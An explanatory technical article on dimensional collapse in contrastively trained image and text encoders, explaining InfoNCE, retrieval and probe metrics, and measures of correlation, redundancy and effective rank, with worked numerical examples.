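# Dimensional collapse in contrastively trained encoders and what correlation between embedding dimensions reveals

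## What does it mean for an encoder's dimensions to collapse?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Each position in the list is a dimension. ResNet-50, a standard image network, outputs 2,048 dimensions, and the text encoder E5-large outputs 1,024. Search and classification software uses the embeddings instead of the raw inputs, on the assumption that inputs with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions.

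Dimensional collapse occurs when embeddings vary across inputs but occupy only part of the embedding space. An encoder with 2,048 dimensions may effectively use far fewer because some are nearly constant or repeat information found in others.

### Contrastive training and the projector

Contrastive training needs no labels, only pairs of inputs that belong together. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made such pairs by randomly altering each picture twice with cropping, colour distortion and blur. Two altered copies of the same picture form a positive pair, and copies of different pictures form negative pairs. Training pulls the vectors of a positive pair together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. Researchers have most often studied collapse in this method, called SimCLR. For text, a positive pair might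 be a question and a passage that answers it.

In SimCLR, Chen and colleagues put a small network, the projector, after the encoder. The projector reduces the encoder's 2,048-number embedding to 128 numbers, and the training objective applies to those rather than to the embedding. After training, they discarded the projector and kept the encoder. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual practice, with a projector of two or three layers.

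The projector is discarded after training, and its output holds less information about the picture than the embedding does. Training pushes the projector's outputs for two altered copies of a picture to match, so information about whatever the alterations change tends to disappear from those outputs. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small networks to predict how far a picture had been rotated. The networks were right 67.6% of the time when given the embedding and 25.6% of the time when given a projector output of the same size, where chance is 25%.

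*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) uses "representation" for the encoder's output and "embedding" for the projector's output. Work on text encoders instead uses "embedding" for the vector that users of the encoder receive, which is what it means below.

### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is the number that training minimizes. Most contrastive encoders use one called InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It works like a multiple-choice question in which the task is to pick the true partner $v_0$ of a vector $u$ from a set that also contains $K$ negatives, $v_1$ to $v_K$.

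$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(u,v_0)/\tau} + e^{\cos(u,v_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{\cos(u,v_K)/\tau}}$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive constant. Dividing by it magnifies differences in similarity, so the negatives most similar to $u$ have the most effect. The exponentials make every term positive, so the fraction can be read as the probability of choosing the right partner. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

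*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the same loss in more compact notation. Some printed versions, including one in Balestriero and colleagues, leave out the logarithm, evidently by mistake.

In this example, a batch contains three inputs A, B and C with partners A′, B′ and C′, and $\tau$ is 0.5. Each input's negatives are the partners of the other two inputs. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

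| | A′ | B′ | C′ | Probability of true partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.679 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.651 |

For A, dividing the similarities by 0.5 gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0.6. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.82, which add up to 9.09. The true partner's share is 6.05 / 9.09 = 0.665, and its negative logarithm is 0.408. Averaging the losses for the three rows gives a batch loss of 0.579.

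For comparison, if the encoder gave every input the same vector, all nine similarities would be 1, every probability would be one third, and the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. The lowest possible loss with three inputs at this temperature is 0.095, reached when each input's vector matches its partner's and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. These three directions lie in a single plane, however many dimensions the vectors have. The formula depends only on the angles between vectors and has no term for individual dimensions.

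Real batches are much larger. SimCLR treats every other altered copy in the batch as a negative, so a batch of 8,192 pictures supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. Partial collapse still occurs, even though spreading out that many vectors should take many dimensions, because of the alterations and how gradient descent acts on stacked layers.

### How researchers score embeddings

A low InfoNCE loss is useful only if the encoder also has good downstream performance, meaning it scores well on tasks it was not trained for.

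The linear probe is the common test for classification. Researchers freeze the encoder, embed a set of labelled images, train a single linear layer to predict the labels from the embeddings, and report the share of correct answers on new images. A linear layer can only weight the dimensions and add them up, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well the encoder has already arranged the information. Chen and colleagues found that training with a nonlinear projector raised accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by more than ten percentage points compared with training without a projector. Accuracy was also more than ten points higher when the probe used the embedding instead of the projector's output.

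For document retrieval, the encoder embeds a query and every document, and the system ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. The usual score is nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. With $r_i$ equal to 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives it as

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

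where IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of a perfect ranking. The result runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a query has two relevant documents and the system puts them at ranks 1 and 4. The DCG is 1 + 0.431 = 1.431, a perfect ranking would earn 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, and the score is 0.877. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, assembled 18 retrieval datasets that many later papers score in this way, and the measure is still current: *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) uses it too.

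A linear probe learns a separate weight for each dimension and can shrink one that repeats another. Plain cosine ranking doesn't reweight the dimensions, so a repeated dimension counts twice.

### Variance, correlation and principal directions

Picture the embeddings of $N$ inputs as a table with one row per input and one column per dimension. The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its entries from the column's mean, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the square root of that. For two columns $a$ and $b$, the covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the Pearson correlation rescales it to lie between −1 and 1:

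$$\text{cov}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-\bar a)(b_n-\bar b), \qquad r(a,b) = \frac{\text{cov}(a,b)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

When the correlation between two embedding dimensions is near 1, they rise and fall together, and when it is near −1, one rises as the other falls. When it is near 0, neither dimension helps predict the other with a straight line.

With $d$ dimensions, the covariances of all pairs fill a $d \times d$ table, the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of this matrix are $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The one with the largest eigenvalue points along the greatest spread of the data, the next along the greatest spread that remains, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the embeddings along its direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the spectrum. (Some papers plot the singular values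 of the covariance matrix, which are the same numbers.)

If two embedding dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are $1+r$ and $1-r$. At $r = 0$ both eigenvalues are 1, and the points spread equally in every direction. At $r = 0.99$ they are 1.99 and 0.01, so 99.5% of the variance lies along one diagonal line. Each dimension still has variance 1, so inspecting them separately would not reveal that the pair has nearly collapsed to one dimension.

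### A ball, a sheet and a point

An encoder with only three dimensions maps each image to a point in 3D space. If it uses the space fully, the points for ten thousand images fill a ball, and the three eigenvalues are about equal. In complete collapse, the encoder gives every image the same vector, so all the points coincide and every eigenvalue is zero. In dimensional collapse, the points lie close to a flat sheet. Different images still get different vectors, but the points vary very little at right angles to the sheet, so one eigenvalue is close to zero. Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022) compares this to a 3D sculpture pressed into a 2D drawing.

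How the sheet lies in the room affects which measurements detect the collapse. If it lies flat on the floor, height is constant, and the other two dimensions may be uncorrelated. If it is tilted, all three dimensions vary, but any two determine the third. Suppose length and width are independent with variance 1 and height is always their average. Height then correlates at 0.71 with each of them, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.5, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue spectrum reveals the collapse in both cases because one eigenvalue is zero, whereas a check on correlations alone would miss it when the sheet is flat.

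Papers define dimensional collapse differently. Balestriero and colleagues describe it as redundancy, with the same information spread across several dimensions. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the spectrum, as the eigenvalues beyond some number of directions falling below a small threshold. This definition requires near-zero variance because exact zeros do not occur in practice, so the measured amount of collapse depends partly on the threshold.

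### Where the term came from

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "dimensional collapse" in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained an encoder without negative pairs, minimising only the squared distance between the projector outputs of two altered copies of an image. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and gave the projector only two outputs so that they could plot the results in two dimensions.

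Without normalisation, Hua and colleagues' network sent every image to a single point, and a linear probe reached 28.56% accuracy. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each dimension to the same variance, the points spread out, but only along a line, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. They called this confinement to a line dimensional collapse and linked it to strong correlation between the axes. A layer that also removed the covariance between the axes spread the points over the plane and raised accuracy to 72.45%.

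The pattern held when they widened the projector's output to 128 dimensions. In the table, mean absolute correlation is the average size of the correlation over all pairs of distinct dimensions.

| Final layer of the projector | Average standard deviation | Mean absolute correlation | Training loss | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Equal variances | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
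| Equal variances, no covariance | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The completely collapsed network has a low correlation, 0.13, so a low correlation doesn't show that a network has avoided collapse unless its dimensions also vary. This network also has the lowest training loss. The correlations are measured on the projector's output and the accuracies on the embedding, so the link between them is indirect.

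Later in 2021, Jing and colleagues reported that dimensions also collapse in contrastive training, even though negative pairs push vectors apart. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional projector outputs for the validation images. About 30 of the matrix's 128 singular values had dropped to zero, according to Meta AI.

Those 30 collapsed directions are in the projector's output, which SimCLR discards after training. Jing and colleagues compared the 2,048-dimensional embeddings of two models and found that the spectrum collapsed in the one trained without a projector but not in the one trained with it. Linear probe accuracy was 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a single linear layer and 51.5% with none. Manna and colleagues also saw the spectrum fall sharply without a projector, but they report that the embedding's covariance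 matrix remains ill-conditioned even with one, meaning that its smallest eigenvalues are tiny compared with its largest.

### Wasted capacity or useful backup?

One expectation is that correlated dimensions waste capacity and so hurt performance. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which all dimensions hold the same value and the vector can represent no more than a single dimension could. On this view, encoders with less correlated dimensions should do better on downstream tasks.

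The other expectation is that correlated dimensions share information, so removing some of them does little harm. Suppose 1,024 dimensions were really 512 distinct ones, each present twice. If half of the 1,024 were deleted at random, about three quarters of the distinct ones would keep at least one copy. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reasons in the opposite direction, taking small losses after such cuts as a sign of redundancy. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) stated the idea as a testable hypothesis that the more correlated a text encoder's dimensions are, the less it should suffer when it loses some of them.

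Either expectation could hold without the other, because one is about the full embedding's score and the other is about the fraction of that score that remains after some dimensions are removed. An encoder whose dimensions repeat one another might score badly and still lose almost nothing when half of them are removed.

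## How is correlation between embedding dimensions measured?

An encoder with 768 dimensions has 294,528 pairs of dimensions, each with its own correlation. To compare encoders, researchers usually average these correlations. The average can be close to zero even when half the dimensions are exact copies of the other half, so some researchers also measure how well the other dimensions predict each one, or how many directions the embeddings spread over.

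### Averaging over all pairs

The mean absolute correlation takes four steps.

1. Encode $N$ inputs, which gives a table with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1.
3. For every pair of columns, multiply the two entries in each row and average the products over the rows. After standardising, this average is the Pearson correlation. The results fill a $d \times d$ correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal.
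4. Drop the minus signs from the entries off the diagonal and average those entries.

$$\text{mean absolute correlation} = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}|r_{ij}|$$

Here is an invented example with four inputs and three dimensions.

| Input | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.6 between dimensions 1 and 2, −0.4 between 1 and 3, and 0.4 between 2 and 3. Their average absolute value is 0.47, while their average with signs is 0.2. Multiplying dimension 1 by −1 in every embedding would change no cosine similarity, but it would lower the average with signs to 0.07. The average absolute value would stay at 0.47, which is why step 4 drops the signs.

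Hua and colleagues take absolute values. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and Müller, in *The Phenomenon of Correlated Representations in Contrastive Learning*, use the formula above and call the result mAC. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, define an average absolute covariance (AAC). They standardise the dimensions first, which turns covariances into correlations, so all three versions give the same number for the same vectors.

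Versions of the measure are computed on different vectors. Hua and colleagues measured the projector's output. Klüttermann and colleagues measured the 100-dimensional output of networks without a projector, trained to recognise the same object in different photographs. Zollikofer and colleagues measured the 512-dimensional embeddings of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024), in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, took the measure from Hua and colleagues but applied it to the encoder's output to describe the encoder directly. Their formula lacks the absolute value bars, though their text describes an average of absolute values. Takeshita and colleagues call their version the mean of the correlation coefficient and say that they follow Hua and colleagues, so they presumably use absolute values too. Since the projector's output can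 collapse while the embedding does not, a figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

### The floor that sampling sets

Two unrelated dimensions rarely show a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. With $N$ inputs, the measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and its average size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

Even when an encoder's dimensions are independent, their expected mean absolute correlation in a sample is 0.050 for 256 inputs, 0.025 for 1,000 and 0.008 for 10,000. Comparing two encoders on samples of different sizes can therefore make them appear to differ when they don't.

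Takeshita and colleagues used 10,000 English paragraphs from Wikipedia and found values of about 0.09 for encoders that they trained from T5, a pretrained language model. Independent errors add in squares, so removing the sampling error would lower a value of 0.0900 only to about 0.0896.

The floor matters more when a few correlations are strong and the rest are zero. In the earlier example, the 1,024 dimensions are really 512 distinct ones, each present twice. Only 512 of the 523,776 pairs have a correlation of 1, so the mean absolute correlation is 0.001. Measured on 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.009, compared with the floor of about 0.008 for embeddings with no repetition.

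Klüttermann and colleagues also used a measure that would detect such copies: the share of dimensions whose correlation with at least one other dimension is above 0.75 or below −0.75. This share was 89% in one network, and it would be 100% in the example of doubled dimensions.

### Predicting one dimension from the others

A correlation involves two dimensions at a time, but a dimension can also repeat information that is spread over many others. Zollikofer and colleagues measure this with linear redundancy. For each dimension $j$, they fit a linear regression that predicts its standardised value $X_j$ from all the other dimensions, $X_{-j}$. The linear redundancy of dimension $j$ is the share of its variance that the regression explains, and the linear redundancy of the embedding, LR, is the average over the dimensions:

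$$\text{LR}_j = 1 - \min_b\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X_{-j}\cdot b - X_j)^2\big], \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\text{LR}_j$$

Here $b$ is the list of regression weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A value of 0 means the other dimensions don't help predict dimension $j$, and 1 means they determine it exactly. For two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, the linear redundancy is 0.9 squared, or 0.81.

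Sampling can inflate this measure much more than it inflates a correlation. A regression with 511 predictors and 10,000 inputs will appear to explain about 5% of the variance of an unrelated dimension, because it fits the noise. To avoid this, Zollikofer and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the inputs and scored it on the other 20%. They also used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and saved time by running it for only a random fifth of the dimensions, about 102 of 512.

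Their non-linear redundancy, NLR, replaces the regression with a small neural network that has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They prove that the three measures always satisfy

$$\text{AAC} \le \sqrt{\text{LR}} \le \sqrt{\text{NLR}}$$

The first inequality holds because the regression could use only the dimension most correlated with dimension $j$. That dimension alone would explain a share of variance equal to the square of its correlation with dimension $j$, and the average correlation is no larger than the largest one. The second inequality holds because a neural network can reproduce any linear regression.

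The first bound is loose. A mean absolute correlation of 0.09 guarantees only that the linear redundancy is at least 0.0081. Zollikofer and colleagues illustrate how far apart the two can be with a dimension that is a scaled sum of the others. Suppose there are 100 independent dimensions with variance 1, and a 101st that equals their sum divided by 10. The 101st has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others, and the remaining pairs have none. Averaged over all 5,050 pairs, the mean absolute correlation is

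$$\frac{100 \times 0.1}{5050} \approx 0.002$$

The linear redundancy is 1, because the first 100 dimensions determine the 101st exactly, and each of the 100 equals ten times the 101st minus the sum of the other 99. Any one dimension can be removed without losing information, but not two, because 100 of the 101 are independent. A linear redundancy of 1 doesn't show how many dimensions are superfluous, since it is also 1 in the example of doubled dimensions, where half are superfluous.

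The measures agree better in trained encoders than these examples suggest. Zollikofer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between AAC and LR, and 0.94 between LR and NLR, across the encoders and image datasets they tested. On CIFAR-10, though, embeddings with the same AAC had more linear redundancy on test images than on training images, so a fair comparison needs to use the same images.

### Dependence without correlation

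The mean absolute correlation is zero exactly when the linear redundancy is zero, but neither implies that the dimensions are independent. In *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) give the example of a number $x$ drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero, together with its square. The square is determined by $x$, but their correlation is zero because the square rises equally on both sides of zero. The same is true of $x$ and $x^2-1$ when $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, since their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[x^3]-\mathbb{E}[x] = 0$.

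Zero linear redundancy does not imply zero non-linear redundancy. Zollikofer and colleagues prove this in Corollary 3.5 with a counterexample that has two independent standard normal dimensions, $X$ and $Y$, and a third, $Z = (X^2-Y^2)/2$. All three correlations are zero, so the linear redundancy is zero. Zollikofer and colleagues put the non-linear redundancy at 1, but the correct value is 1/3. $X$ and $Y$ determine $Z$, but $Y$ and $Z$ determine only the size of $X$, not its sign. The best prediction of $X$ is therefore always zero, which explains none of its variance, and the same is true of $Y$. Both values are above zero, so the counterexample still works.

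Embedding dimensions can depend on one another even when their non-linear redundancy is zero. De Plaen and colleagues point out that a value of zero shows only that the other dimensions do not help predict a dimension's average value. For example, when embeddings have length 1 and their directions are spread evenly, if one dimension is close to 1, all the others must be close to 0. But each dimension is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the others are, so the best prediction is always zero. Software for cosine search often scales embeddings to length 1, which makes some dependence of this kind unavoidable.

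### Counting directions

The rank of the embedding table is the number of independent directions that the embeddings span. Klüttermann and colleagues call $D - \text{rank}$ the number of correlated features, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. This number is 512 for the doubled dimensions and 1 for the scaled sum.

$D - \text{rank}$ can change while the mean absolute correlation stays the same. When Klüttermann and colleagues gave their network a wider output, $D - \text{rank}$ rose and the mean absolute correlation barely changed. The same pattern appears in a simple model where every output dimension is a random mixture of the same 50 independent signals. The mean absolute correlation is about 0.11 whether the output has 100 dimensions or 200, but $D - \text{rank}$ is 50 in the first case and 150 in the second.

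Rank counts a direction with almost no variance the same as any other. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that in real data many or all of the singular values are non-zero, so the count needs a threshold, as does the spectral definition of collapse.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that needs no threshold. Divide each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so that the shares $p_k$ add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

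$$p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly $k$. Otherwise it is lower than the rank and need not be a whole number. Del Giudice (2020) describes this kind of measure as the equivalent number of uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance.

Two dimensions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum gives shares of 0.95 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.199, so the effective rank is $e^{0.199} = 1.22$. The ordinary rank is 2, so $D - \text{rank}$ is 0. Roy and Vetterli's example has four dimensions arranged as if on a ring, with a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours and $\rho^2$ between opposites. At $\rho = 0.9$ the rank is still 4, but the effective rank is 1.49.

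Papers differ in which numbers they put into the formula. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, as above. *RankMe* (2022), which uses effective rank to predict downstream performance, uses the singular values of the embedding table instead. For centred embeddings, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so they are closer to one another and the effective rank is higher. The two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9 would have an effective rank of 1.62 instead of 1.22. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same convention.

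The participation ratio is another soft count of directions:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio also equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight, so the participation ratio is never higher than the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, for example, when the participation ratio is 50, the 50 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance. The other directions may still contain useful information.

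Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, wanted a score for how evenly embeddings fill the space. Researchers had often used the average cosine similarity between random pairs, but that depends heavily on the mean of the embeddings. Subtracting the mean can make a badly stretched cloud of points look perfectly even. IsoScore instead rotates the embeddings to their principal directions, lists the variance along each one, and measures how far this list is from one in which all the variances are equal. It runs from 0, when the points lie on a line, to 1, when they spread equally in every direction. If they use $k$ out of $d$ dimensions equally, the score is $(k-1)/(d-1)$, so three dimensions out of nine give 0.25. The algebra of the formula reduces to

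$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}$$

For a fixed number of dimensions, then, IsoScore and the participation ratio always rank encoders in the same order.

### From correlations to directions

The participation ratio links correlation to the number of directions in use. The sum of a covariance matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. If every dimension has variance 1, the covariance matrix is the correlation matrix. Its $d$ diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $d$. The squared entries add up to $d$ from the diagonal plus $d(d-1)$ times the mean squared correlation, $\overline{\rho^2}$, from everywhere else. Therefore

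$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{d^2}{d + d(d-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}}$$

Even small correlations matter in this formula because there are so many of them. Take a mean absolute correlation of 0.09 and 768 dimensions, the width of T5's base version. If the correlations roughly follow a normal distribution around zero, the mean squared correlation is $0.09^2 \times \pi/2$, or 0.0127. The participation ratio is then

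$$\frac{768}{1 + 767 \times 0.0127} \approx 71$$

No pair of dimensions needs to be strongly correlated for 768 dimensions to have only about 71 effective directions.

Takeshita and colleagues also report IsoScores of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 for their T5 encoders. With 768 dimensions, these correspond to participation ratios of about 55 to 62, which are close to the estimate from the correlations. That estimate may be a little high because IsoScore also accounts for unequal variances, or because strong correlations are more common in the encoder than they would be under a normal distribution.

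Without the assumption about the distribution, a mean absolute correlation of 0.09 across 768 dimensions only limits the participation ratio to between about 11 and 106. The ratio is highest when every correlation has the same absolute value, and lowest when about 231 dimensions are identical and the rest are independent.

The table compares the measures on invented embeddings in which every dimension has variance 1. The values are exact, with no sampling error.

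| Embeddings | Mean absolute correlation | Linear redundancy | Effective rank | Participation ratio | $D$ − rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 independent dimensions | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 512 independent dimensions, each present twice | 0.001 | 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 100 independent dimensions and their scaled sum | 0.002 | 1 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 1 |
| 231 identical dimensions and 537 independent ones | 0.09 | 0.30 | 149 | 11 | 230 |
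| Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0 |

The embeddings with doubled dimensions have lost half their directions and those with the scaled sum have lost one in 101, but their mean absolute correlations are nearly the same. The embeddings in the fourth row span 538 directions, but a single large eigenvalue reduces their participation ratio to 11.

Sampling error affects these counts too. Chun and colleagues show that using too few inputs makes the participation ratio too low. When the sample includes every dimension but only $N$ inputs, their approximation becomes

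$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

If the true participation ratio is 71, a sample of 10,000 inputs gives about 70.5, but a batch of 256 gives about 56. Chance correlations, which also cause the floor on the mean absolute correlation, lower the estimate by adding about $1/N$ to the mean squared correlation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an error in the opposite direction, which occurs when each row of the table is an average of noisy measurements. The noise spreads roughly equally in all directions and makes the participation ratio too high. The paper removes both errors by splitting the data into two halves and comparing one with the other.

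### Rotating the axes

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance and cosine similarity unchanged, so a search engine would return the same results. But it changes the individual dimensions, and therefore the mean absolute correlation between them.

In the earlier example, the two dimensions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so the points lie close to a diagonal line. Rotating them by 45 degrees puts the line along one axis, and the new dimensions have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and a correlation of 0. The mean absolute correlation falls from 0.9 to 0, and the linear redundancy from 0.81 to 0. The effective rank stays at 1.22 because, as Roy and Vetterli prove, a rotation doesn't change it. The participation ratio, IsoScore and $D - \text{rank}$ don't change either.

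For any encoder, rotating the embeddings to align with their principal directions reduces the mean absolute correlation between dimensions to zero without changing any search result, even if the embeddings fill only a few directions.

Truncation is different because it removes particular dimensions, so its effect depends on the axes. Before the rotation, removing either dimension leaves half of the total variance. After it, removing one dimension leaves 95% and removing the other leaves 5%. The effective rank is 1.22 both before and after the rotation, so it does not determine how much variance truncation leaves.

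### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standardising makes the correlation between two dimensions independent of their scale, but it also hides when a dimension has nearly stopped varying. Suppose two independent dimensions have variances of 1 and 0.0001. Their correlation is 0, and after standardising they look equally useful and have an effective rank of 2. The effective rank computed from the original covariance matrix is 1.001. Hua and colleagues' completely collapsed network is the extreme case, with a correlation of only 0.13. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth therefore report the average standard deviation of the dimensions alongside the mean absolute correlation.

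In the rotated example above, standardising after the rotation would also raise the effective rank from 1.22 to 2. The effective rank therefore depends on the choice of axes when it is computed from the correlation matrix, but not when it is computed from the covariance matrix.

A drawback of the covariance matrix is that one dimension with a very large variance can dominate the result. If 767 independent dimensions have variance 1 and one more has variance 1,000, the participation ratio is about 3. That low figure is informative for cosine search, because the large dimension also dominates the similarities. The correlation matrix is often a better guide for linear probes, because they can reweight the dimensions.

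## Why does collapse happen when the loss pushes embeddings apart?

Jing and colleagues trained a SimCLR model for 100 epochs, and its projector's output collapsed despite the negative pairs. They gave two explanations and proved each for a network simple enough to solve on paper. The first is that weights shrink in directions where augmentation, the random alteration that produces positive pairs, changes an input more than inputs differ from one another. The second is that stacked layers make strong directions grow so much faster than weak ones that the weak ones stay small.

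### Augmentation that outweighs the data

Take an encoder that is a single weight matrix $W$, so that an input $x$ becomes $z = Wx$, and let augmentation add random noise to $x$. Jing and colleagues used an InfoNCE loss based on squared distances instead of cosines, and assumed training steps so small that training becomes a smooth flow. The weights then change at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1)$$

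$\hat\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the differences between different inputs, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is the covariance of the differences between two augmented copies of the same input. InfoNCE's probabilities weight both matrices, so a negative that closely resembles the true partner counts for more, and a pair the network already matches confidently counts for less.

Pushing negatives apart strengthens $W$ along directions in which inputs differ, and pulling copies together weakens it along directions in which copies differ. If $\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$ stayed constant, the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ would change by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$. At $t = 10$, they would be 148 times larger for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 148 times smaller for $\lambda = -0.5$.

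Jing and colleagues simulated this with a 16 × 16 weight matrix. Differences between inputs had variance 1 in all 16 directions, while differences between copies had variance $k$ in eight noisy directions and none in the other eight. Ignoring the weighting, $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean directions and $1-k$ in the noisy ones, so it turns negative there once $k$ exceeds 1. With strong noise, some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches inputs along each principal direction, dropped towards zero, so the outputs filled only part of the 16-dimensional space.

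### Does the noise cancel out?

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, argued that plain InfoNCE does not collapse in this setting, because the negatives are noisy too. Suppose the data have variance $a$ along some direction and augmentation adds independent noise of variance $c$ to every copy. The difference between two copies of one input then has variance $2c$, and the difference between copies of different inputs has variance $2a + 2c$. When the outputs are close to zero, the pushes and pulls have about equal weight, so the noise cancels and the net effect is proportional to $2a$. Weights that have nearly vanished along a direction therefore start to grow again, provided the data vary along it.

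Jing and colleagues kept the spread between inputs at 1 for every $k$ in their simulation, which rules out this cancellation. Their theorem also assumes that $\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$ is fixed, although this difference changes whenever the weights do.

Noise still shrinks a direction in the analysis by Ziyin and colleagues. For Gaussian data, their approximate solution for the squared weight along a direction is

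$$w^2 = \frac{a}{2(a+c)^2}$$

With $a = 1$, this is 0.5 when there is no noise and 0.004 when the noise variance is 10. If eight of 16 directions were clean and eight had that much noise, the participation ratio of the outputs for unaltered inputs would be 8.1, close to the 8 it would be if the noisy directions had disappeared. In a simulation with 32-dimensional data, Ziyin and colleagues likewise found that the smallest singular values shrank but never reached zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether the values reach exactly zero, and a measure of collapse that uses a threshold could miss it.

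Exact collapse returns under some common choices of loss and training. Weight decay constantly shrinks all weights a little, and a direction disappears if the data's variance along it is no larger than the strength of the decay. Scaling the outputs to a fixed length, as a cosine loss effectively does, matters more. The directions then share a fixed total, so one can vanish because it is noisier than the others.

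Ziyin and colleagues derive a condition for collapse. If there are ten directions, the average squared length is 1, and only one direction has noise, that direction collapses once its noise variance reaches about 29% of its data variance. In their simulation with normalised outputs, the weakest directions also collapsed long before the noise variance matched the data variance.

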